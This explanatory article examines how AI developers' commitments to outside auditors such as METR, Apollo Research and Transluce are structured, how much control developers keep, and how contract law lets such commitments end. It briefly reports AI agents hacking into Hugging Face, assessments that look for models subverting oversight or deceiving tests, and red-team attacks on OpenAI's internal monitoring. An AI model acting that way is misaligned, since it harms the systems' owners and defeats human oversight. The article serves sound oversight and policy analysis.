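# How AI Developers' Commitments to External Auditors End

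## What an external auditor of an AI developer does, and why the ending matters

An external auditor of an AI developer is an outside body that checks the company's safety claims, or the practices behind them, against evidence. The developers concerned are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train and release the most advanced AI models. Some auditors are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what new models can do and what risks follow. Others are commercial firms, such as the consultancy Accenture, or government institutes in Britain and the United States that test models before release. Many call themselves evaluators or assessors, but the role is the same.

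Nearly all of this work happens because the developer has agreed to it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published two months later. Such a promise is a commitment, whether it is a public pledge, a contract or both. An engagement is one defined piece of work under a commitment, with its own scope and dates. An engagement can finish on schedule while the commitment stays in force. A commitment can also lapse without anyone breaking a contract if the two sides never sign the next engagement.

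### From scope to report

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the work should run. It is a proposal by researchers at policy institutes, universities and several auditing bodies. Under the proposal, an audit starts with a contract that sets which risks, systems and dates it covers. The proposal would also let the auditor widen that scope as the work goes on, because a company can comply fully with a narrow scope and still leave its worst risks unexamined.

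The auditor next needs access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view inside, such as the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Auditors may also need internal risk assessments, decision logs, and interviews with staff. They then test the model on their own sets of dangerous tasks, try to break the safeguards, and repeat some of the developer's experiments to check the results.

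A finding is a problem that the auditor reports and that calls for a response. Under the proposal, the developer sees the draft and may correct errors of fact, and the record keeps the developer's objections. Remediation is the developer's work to fix the problem, and verification is the auditor's own check that the fix works. (Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for confirming any claim a company makes.) The report sets out the scope and what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. It then gives the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended fixes. The board gets the full text, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version.

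Real engagements need not follow that order. If the auditor first recommends fixes in the report, and the engagement ends the day the report comes out, the auditor never checks whether they worked. The public then has only the developer's word that the problem is gone. The same paper describes a better practice among penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own computers. Tester and client fix weaknesses in rounds instead of treating the test as a single pass or fail.

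### Tests, reviews, embedded work and audits

The most common kind of outside assessment is the capability test, which measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. The developer gives the assessor access to the model through an interface before release, often for only days and rarely for more than a few weeks. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version comes too late. Its main example is an incident in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo is arguing for the kind of work it wants to do, but its point about timing holds regardless of that interest.

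METR's early history shows how little a test of this kind may commit anyone to. METR, then a team inside the Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. When outsiders came to think of it as the companies' auditor, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited either model, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and no one had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release. It could not retrain GPT-4 for specific tasks, and it never saw the version that OpenAI released.

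In a review of a developer's own risk report, the auditor assesses the company's argument that its models are safe enough. For its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and other material. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. An auditor can now publicly contradict a developer based on documents the public has not seen. The weakness of this method is that the auditor starts from the developer's argument, so the review may miss a danger the company left out.

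In an embedded assessment, the auditor's staff work inside the company. Six people from METR have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Working inside a company does not guarantee broad access. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four firms assessing OpenAI can read its internal messaging, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that the field has no standards for such work yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Some embedded teams also work mainly to inform the company rather than the public. Goodfire, one of the four, will analyse models during training and publish some work, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four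 firms*.

An audit in the strict sense needs more than any of these. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor therefore needs claims or standards to check against, and Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' claims are often too vague to check. They wrote that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at their lowest level, and conceded that some other fields would not call work at that level an audit.

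The terms of METR's work have changed a lot since it rejected the title of auditor. It once worked under a secrecy agreement, but Infobae reports that Anthropic now cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's staff see what Anthropic's own risk teams see, apart from customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture. METR's role still depends on Anthropic's agreement.

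### What "finished" means at each level of assurance

How much outsiders can rely on an audit depends on its depth. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Authors' rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface; a little internal information; the company's written statements | $300,000–600,000 |
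| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; internal safety documents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision the auditor chooses | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections without warning, by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

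These levels are a proposal, which the authors call preliminary sketches, with "very high uncertainty" about the costs. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they know the work but also stand to gain from more of it. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They considered the two upper levels not yet feasible, and guessed that both could be reached in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

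An AAL-1 engagement ends as most consulting jobs do: the agreed period runs out, and the auditor delivers a report and leaves. The sample conclusion for this level begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". If the developer loosens a content filter the following week, that conclusion is still true of the three weeks but no longer describes the product.

At AAL-2, an audit naturally covers one release decision. The auditor repeats the company's internal tests, confirms that staff followed the release procedure, and checks that customers get the same model it examined. The audit ends when the auditor has enough direct evidence about that release and the practices around it, and the next release requires new work.

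The word becomes less accurate at AAL-3. The sample conclusion for that level opens with the auditor's "continuous visibility into all major training runs and deployments", which an auditor can't claim once it has left the company. The auditor watches large decisions as the company makes them, and its certificate degrades automatically when something material changes, although the field has not agreed on how big a change is material. When such a contract expires, the assurance ends too, even if the auditor has done everything it promised.

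An AAL-4 audit has no delivery date. Like arms-control inspection, it assumes that the developer will use every opportunity to deceive. A month's gap in the audit could be enough for a hidden training run, and an auditor who came back afterwards might not be able to rule one out. The audit could properly end only if the developer stopped the activity being audited or someone with authority decided that it no longer needed watching.

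An auditor's departure therefore marks the ordinary end of a job at the bottom of the scale, but withdraws assurance at the top. The embedded pilots of 2026 fall in between. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models subvert their own oversight, both during and after training. This resembles the top of the scale because it involves monitoring, but it has a fixed end date. When the four months end, Apollo may have completed its engagement, but outsiders will still know less about the next training run than about the last one.

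### The developer's hand on the door

The central difficulty is that the developer chooses the auditor, controls access and can usually leave the arrangement. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers take part voluntarily and hold most of the leverage over terms, and that auditors who want to see the next model may feel pressure to soften what they say about this one. Even an unpaid auditor has something to lose. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but that companies have given it access and free use of their models. Accenture has more at stake because Anthropic pays it directly for assessment work and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two already run a joint business group.

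While an auditor has found little, keeping it on takes some of the developer's staff time and earns the developer some trust. If the auditor then finds a failing safeguard a month before its report is due, and the fix would delay a launch, the developer has much more to lose by continuing the audit, just when the public most needs it to continue. If developers can end audits easily and without anyone noticing, the audits that survive will tend to be the ones that found little, and outsiders should be less reassured by them.

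The events of 2026 are partly evidence against this. After the Hugging Face hack, METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety group, and later began looking into Anthropic's own incidents. Developers let auditors in when things were going badly. But those failures were already public, and a company under public suspicion gains from a credible witness. The reasons to leave should be strongest when only the developer and its auditor know the auditor's findings, and those cases are the hardest to count.

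Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Because the regulator sends the examiners, a bank cannot remove one whose findings it dislikes. An AI developer with a voluntary commitment may be able to remove its auditor for that reason, so the terms for ending the arrangement matter as much as the terms of access.

The first question is who may end the commitment: the developer, the auditor, both, or neither before a set date. Cutting off access counts too, because a developer that keeps the contract but closes its logs to the auditor has effectively ended the audit. Brundage and colleagues want agreements to state when a developer may restrict or revoke access.

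Commitments also end on different grounds. Completion means that the developer has done what it committed to do. Termination for cause requires a reason on an agreed list, such as a breach of confidentiality. Termination for convenience requires no reason. Where a contract allows it, the list of causes protects nobody, because a developer that wants to leave never has to use the list.

A developer might have to give its auditor ninety days' notice but have no duty to tell the public, so it could make a silent exit without breaking the contract. The auditor's right to speak then matters a great deal. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and an auditor with that right could presumably say that its access had shrunk. Infobae reports that groups in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio,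 need the company's approval before they publish findings.

The last issue is what continues after the engagement ends. Suppose that on the final day the auditor has reported a serious flaw and the developer has not fixed it. If the duty to fix it ends with the engagement, ending the engagement early removes that duty. If the duty survives but the auditor's access does not, the developer must still fix the flaw, but nobody outside the company can check the work.

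## The agreements in place at the end of 2026

Most of the commitments in force at the end of 2026 go back to promises that two chief executives made that September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access on 12 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi.

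Reuters reported no end date for either promise. Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who has since left OpenAI, describing Altman's as a promise of "continued" access. If he is right, no visit of fixed length could satisfy it. But Altman made the promise to the public rather than to a particular auditor, and nobody wrote down what would count as keeping it.

OpenAI then asked assessors to test four areas and follow seven principles, one of which gives the developer time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Software companies ask the same of people who discover security holes, with good reason, since a published flaw can help attackers. In a short engagement, though, the time for fixing may run past the end of the auditor's access, leaving the auditor unable to verify the fix.

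### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. It has four layers. Each company runs its own controls on its models, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An outside auditor then assesses them, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

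The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clauses. Each signatory agrees to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The quoted clauses contain no end date, withdrawal procedure, penalty or enforcement body, and they don't specify how often assessments must happen. A company that hired an auditor for one review and none the following year could argue that it had kept its commitment, and critics would find little in the quoted clauses to refute it.

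The clauses are equally loose about who does the auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord prescribes no single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to set standards. A developer could therefore replace its auditor with a friendlier one and remain within the accord. The quoted text makes the board committee responsible for seeing that the company fixes its problems. It gives the auditor no role in checking the fixes and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's report.

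The one successor the signatories allowed for is legislation. They wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops, and that their companies are committed to them whether or not the law requires it. Read generously, this promise has no end date, but it would be stronger if it set a date for the first audit.

### Who controls the report

On 5 October, three weeks after Amodei and Altman had promised the opposite, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people familiar with the private talks cited in a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that embedded auditors would carry trade secrets to rivals. The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another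 at the same time.

Both companies partly disputed the story. Anthropic said that the description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions. Neither answer rules out control over part of a report, which is where a dispute would arise. The information a developer considers its most valuable secret, such as how it trained a model, may be what an auditor needs to cite to show that the model is dangerous.

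Older contracts gave the developer even more control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One requires the tester to get OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Another makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester could not have told the public what its contract said about ending early. A third ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they may not all come from the same contract, and none of them deals with termination. They show that some duties were meant to continue after the work ended, and that the ones OpenAI chose to print protect OpenAI.

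The Hugging Face investigation shows how auditors' fear of losing access can affect a report even when no auditor leaves. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Reuters, the two groups edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback, and said that the published version leaves out nothing else that mattered to what they concluded. Both groups still defended the report and spoke well of the access OpenAI had given them by the end, but they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

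Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September setting out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access.

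### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. The company gives six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and has no veto over what METR publishes. METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions as long as it does not reveal what they hide. According to UA.News, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the study of whether models do what their makers intend. That may matter as much as the access to internal systems, because an auditor who can only read documents will rarely learn about problems that nobody wrote down.

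METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out only narrow investigations, while those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR has similar publication rights but much deeper access. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards. Movement between tiers therefore depends on Anthropic's judgement of the auditor's most recent work. The Reuters report does not rule out a move to a lower tier.

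Anthropic's third evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. In September, Anthropic said that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator but that the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. It also says that it is in early talks with Hugging Face.

The Reuters report gives no length for METR's stay, no notice period and no grounds on which either side could end it. That is the largest gap in an arrangement that ranks high on the assurance scale. Anthropic has given up the power to stop METR from publishing its findings, but not necessarily the power to end METR's work before it finds more. A developer that cannot edit its auditor's findings has, if anything, more reason to dismiss the auditor. METR could presumably report a dismissal, since it has said that its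 report will openly describe the scope, access and limits of its work (Reuters, republished by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). It is less clear whether that would cover an exit partway through, before any report exists.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports make it easier for outsiders to notice if the relationship ends. According to METR's list of updates, it reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February report on 8 May, and the same chapter in the August report on 5 November. It also published a review of the chapter on misalignment on 20 October. Each review is a separate engagement, so Anthropic could decline to commission another without breaking an agreement. But anyone who has read both reviews of the automated research chapter will expect a third when the next risk report appears, and can ask why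 if there isn't one. Readers would have no such expectation of an embedded team with no fixed publication date.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies what goes on inside them. The announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on scope, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, cool-off periods and responsible disclosure before publication. Cool-off periods normally keep people from moving straight to a competitor, so these duties would begin when the engagement ends. OpenAI said it planned further embedded work in the longer term, according to ITPro.

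**Apollo Research** has the longest engagement whose length is public, at four months. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Each report will include the questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

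The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. During the four-month engagement, Apollo can look for records that confirm what an engineer told it. Afterwards it presumably can't, so publishing anything still unconfirmed depends on OpenAI's attestation.

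**METR** has agreed to look for misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will have access to saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. It sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI admits in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October.

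METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would cover the monitoring systems themselves, and they have yet to settle its scope. One reason to want the assessment is that a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks in October attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities, as METR reported. The wider test would come close to the check the White House Accord asks for on whether monitoring works as intended. It is also the easiest part of the package to abandon, because OpenAI could let the talks about scope lapse without terminating anything.

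**Goodfire** will analyse the inside of models during training runs, mainly to inform OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. ITPro's account gives no end date for Goodfire's work or for METR's. If Goodfire's work ended early, OpenAI would lose some useful advice, but the public would lose little because the work gives it little assurance.

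**Transluce** has described its terms more fully than the others, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot runs for six weeks, from early December through the winter holidays to mid-January. Transluce's staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs on models after training to catch deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI pays Transluce only the cost of computing, equipment and desk space, and approves each team member in advance.

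Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, but may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives the complete text, including those findings.

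That restriction has no stated end. Suppose Transluce finds in December that tests fail to catch deception in an unreleased model, and OpenAI releases the model in March. Transluce does not say in its announcement whether it could then publish the result. The announcement also leaves out who may end the pilot early, on what grounds and with how much notice.

Transluce and OpenAI "intend" to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with details still to come. According to the OpenAI text that thezvi quotes, the follow-up would last about eight weeks and would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This is probably the more valuable half of the work, because a good test doesn't protect anyone if the company ignores the result. The agreement commits them only to the pilot, which is the less sensitive half and would still finish on schedule if the follow-up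 never happened. The follow-up depends on goodwill.

### Whether this keeps Altman's promise

Critics immediately said that it does not. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of auditors but found the access nothing like an employee's. He objected to the limits on messaging and conversations that Von Arx had criticised, to the short length of the pilots, and to the fact that none of the four auditors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord asks for much less than Altman promised. A company that moves from a stronger promise to a weaker one can abandon part of its commitment without announcing a withdrawal.

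Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's control over the inquiry. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The article's complaint that OpenAI has the final say is right about access but less fair about conclusions, because Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers what OpenAI withheld.

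Conversations with staff are the weakest point of the Apollo terms. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio, so the employee would have to raise any concern about the company in front of it. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, all closely involved in the METR investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. All three, including Balesni, now say that the new terms let OpenAI hide what it wants. They have a grievance against their former employer, and OpenAI may have been justified in firing them, but an employee deciding whether to speak to an auditor will have noticed the firings.

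OpenAI replied by pointing to the lack of standards for such work and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

Some of this is right. OpenAI gave four outside groups access without being legally required to, and its publication terms for Apollo and Transluce are better than those Anthropic gives SecureBio, which needs permission to publish at all. The point about standards is weaker, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier and OpenAI could have copied that example. The best evidence against OpenAI comes from Transluce, one of its own assessors, which had reason to be polite but writes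 that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

If OpenAI widens the access in 2027, the pilots will look like a sensible first step, and critics will have been impatient. Otherwise, Altman's promise will have ended without anyone breaking a contract, because the narrower agreements that replaced it can all be fulfilled as written.

| Arrangement | What the auditor can see | Who controls publication | Length and ending |
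|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, six companies | Left to each company and its auditor | Auditor reports to a board committee; the clauses in The Western Journal require no public report | No end date, exit procedure or penalty in those clauses |
| Anthropic and METR | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see | METR, with narrow redactions that it may dispute | No end date or exit terms in the report carried by CNA |
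| Anthropic and SecureBio | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | One review; wider access possible afterwards |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Not settled in September | Not settled in September | Not settled in September |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Apollo, with redactions; staff information needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | Four months and two reports |
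| OpenAI and METR | Saved models and records from one training run | No specific terms in ITPro's account | One training run; a second assessment if the two sides agree its scope |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The inside of models during training | Goodfire publishes some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | No end date in ITPro's account |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up intended for early 2027; no early-exit or notice terms in its announcement |

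## Which promises the law will enforce, and how they end by default

Few of the arrangements announced in 2026 had published terms for ending early. Where a contract lacks such terms, courts apply default rules, which mostly favor the side that wants to leave. These rules apply only if a contract exists, which depends on the form of the promise. American contract law comes mainly from state courts, many of which follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law written by a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. English courts reach similar results on most points.

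### A public pledge

A promise normally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something the promisor asked for in exchange, called consideration. Consideration need not be money, and the nineteenth-century definitions in Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*, teaching materials for law students, include giving up a legal right at the other party's request. Sam Altman asked for nothing in return when he promised employee-like access in September.

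Without consideration, a promise may be unenforceable even if someone gave up a lot by relying on it. In *Kirksey v. Kirksey*, an Alabama case from the 1840s reprinted in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, a man wrote to his brother's widow that if she came to see him, he would give her a place to raise her family. She gave up her home and moved more than sixty miles, but after two years he made her leave. The judge who wrote the opinion thought her trouble in moving was enough consideration, but his colleagues thought the man had only offered a gift, so she lost the $200 a jury had awarded her.

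Promissory estoppel, the doctrine in section 90 of the Restatement, now softens that result. A promise can bind without consideration if the promisor should reasonably expect someone to act on it, someone does, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. In *Drennan v. Star Paving* (1958), a paving company tried to withdraw a low bid that a contractor had already used to win a job. The California Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to hold the company liable for the extra cost of a replacement.

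Courts may award less than the promise was worth. In one of the Restatement's examples, a distributor wrongly tells a man that he will soon have a franchise to sell radios. The man spends $1,150 preparing, and can recover that amount but not the profits he expected. An auditor that hired staff because a developer had publicly promised it access could perhaps recover their wages on the same basis. A court would be much less likely to order the developer to provide the access.

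The promise must also be definite. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), two parents in Maine had talked for years of leaving land to their children, and then let their daughter build a $200,000 house on it. The trial judge found their statements too vague to enforce. The state's highest court sent the case back because the judge had not considered what the parents did afterward. A developer that makes a vague pledge and then gives an auditor desks and accounts may likewise find it harder to argue that the pledge was too vague to enforce.

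A pledge with no end date lasts until the company withdraws it. After that nobody can reasonably rely on it, so section 90 mostly protects what people spent beforehand. English law protects them less. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), the Court of Appeal refused to let a woman sue on her former husband's promise of £100 a year, because promissory estoppel can be a defence to a claim but cannot create one. A developer that wanted to bind itself in England could make its pledge by deed, a formal witnessed document that needs no consideration, and name the people entitled to enforce it.

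### A contract with an auditor

An agreement between a developer and an auditor usually contains promises on both sides, so consideration is rarely in doubt, even when no money changes hands. Samuel Williston, who wrote a leading American treatise on contracts, imagined a man telling a tramp to walk round the corner and buy a coat on the man's credit. The walk does nothing for the man, so the coat is a gift. METR's risk assessments are unpaid, but they give Anthropic a credible outside review, so the arrangement looks like a bargain.

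Normally only the two parties can sue. If the contract covers a fixed period, a party that leaves early without a right to do so breaks it. OpenAI would be in breach if it shut Apollo Research out in the second month of their four-month engagement, unless the contract allowed that. A contract with no end date is much easier to leave. In *Consolidated Theatres v. Theatrical Stage Employees Union* (1968), California's highest court told judges to look for an express end date, then for one that the nature of the deal implies. If they find neither, the contract lasts for a reasonable time, after which either side can leave on reasonable notice. Courts in many other states let either side leave on reasonable notice without first waiting a reasonable time. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, although their contracts may specify another state's law.

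English judges also usually imply a right to end a contract on reasonable notice, sometimes even when its wording suggests permanence. In 1929 a water company agreed to supply a Staffordshire hospital at a fixed price "at all times hereafter". Inflation later made the price very low, and in 1978 the Court of Appeal held that the company could end the agreement on reasonable notice. A promise of "continued" access, as Mikita Balesni described Altman's, could probably be ended the same way.

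How much notice is reasonable depends largely on how long the other side needs to adjust. An auditor with six people working inside a developer might get a few months to find them other work. That time is unrelated to how long they need to finish examining a model, so a lawful notice period could run out in the middle of an investigation.

Many contracts avoid disputes about notice by including a termination for convenience clause, which lets a party end the contract without cause. These clauses grew out of American military procurement, where the government needed to stop buying supplies when a war ended. In *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), a federal appeals court held that judges should not interfere unless the government acted in bad faith or clearly abused its discretion. Courts generally enforce the clauses between private companies too. A court may find that a party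 that can leave without any notice has promised nothing, but even a short notice period usually solves that problem.

Judges disagree about whether motive matters when a company uses a clause that lets it end a contract without giving a reason. Maryland's highest court held in *Questar Builders v. CB Flooring* (2009) that a company must use such a clause in good faith. In *TSG Building Services v South Anglia Housing* (2013), an English judge declined to add that limit to a clause that let either side leave. Even where good faith is required, an auditor dismissed because of its findings would have to prove that they were the reason, and the developer could usually point to cost or security instead.

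### A contract that gives someone else rights

A contract can also give rights to someone who did not sign it. Under section 302 of the Restatement, an outsider can enforce a promise as an intended beneficiary if the parties meant it to benefit that person and a right to sue fits their intentions. An incidental beneficiary, who only happens to gain from the contract, cannot sue.

Courts would probably treat the public as incidental beneficiaries of an audit agreement, because nearly everyone gains when an auditor finds a dangerous flaw. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), California's highest court held that unemployed residents of East Los Angeles could not sue companies that had taken federal money to train and hire them and allegedly did not provide the jobs. The contracts required the companies to repay the government if they failed, and the court saw no sign that the government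 had meant to give residents a claim as well. If people who were supposed to get jobs could not enforce those contracts, someone worried about an unsafe AI model has little hope of enforcing an audit agreement that does not mention them.

English law is clearer but requires more precise drafting. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it, or if the term is meant to benefit that person and nothing shows the parties wanted to exclude a claim. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Lawyers routinely add a sentence excluding the Act.

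A developer and its auditor could name a government testing institute or a nonprofit as the outsider. But in both countries, the original parties can usually cancel the outsider's right without its consent until it has accepted the right or relied on it. Even after that, the outsider can enforce only what was promised. If the developer can leave on ninety days' notice, the institute can insist on the ninety days but probably not on a longer period.

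### What a court can do about a broken promise

Damages aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A dismissed auditor can therefore claim its lost fee, minus the costs it saves. If the developer could lawfully have left on ninety days' notice, the claim is usually limited to ninety days' fees. An unpaid auditor such as METR, or one paid only its costs, such as Transluce, may have almost nothing to claim. Damages also do not cover the risk to the public that the audit would have uncovered, because the public is not a party to the contract and the risk is hard to price.

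Courts are reluctant to order specific performance, which means making a party do what the contract requires, when they would have to supervise a long relationship. They are also unlikely to order a developer to continue a contract that it could end the next day. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, refused to make a supermarket stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because the parties would keep returning to court to argue over whether the supermarket was complying. The judges were more willing to order a definite result, such as finishing a building. A court might well order a developer to hand over a listed set of logs, or to publish a notice that the audit has ended, even if it would not order six months of cooperation.

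The parties could instead agree on an exit payment in advance. American courts enforce a fixed sum for breach if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, and otherwise strike it down as a penalty. Since the auditor's loss is small, a sum large enough to deter a developer may fail that test. A fee for exercising a contractual right to leave is more likely to be enforced, because a developer that pays it has not broken the contract. English courts have more freedom to enforce such payments. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, although the operator had lost nothing directly, because it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free. An auditor could argue that it has a similar interest in not losing access just before it reports.

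The size of the payment is still a problem. Even a payment equal to a year's fees for the deepest kind of audit might not deter a company as large as OpenAI. A much larger payment would deter the developer, but would also give the auditor a reason to get itself dismissed. The money could go to a charity instead, but then it would be less closely tied to the auditor's loss.

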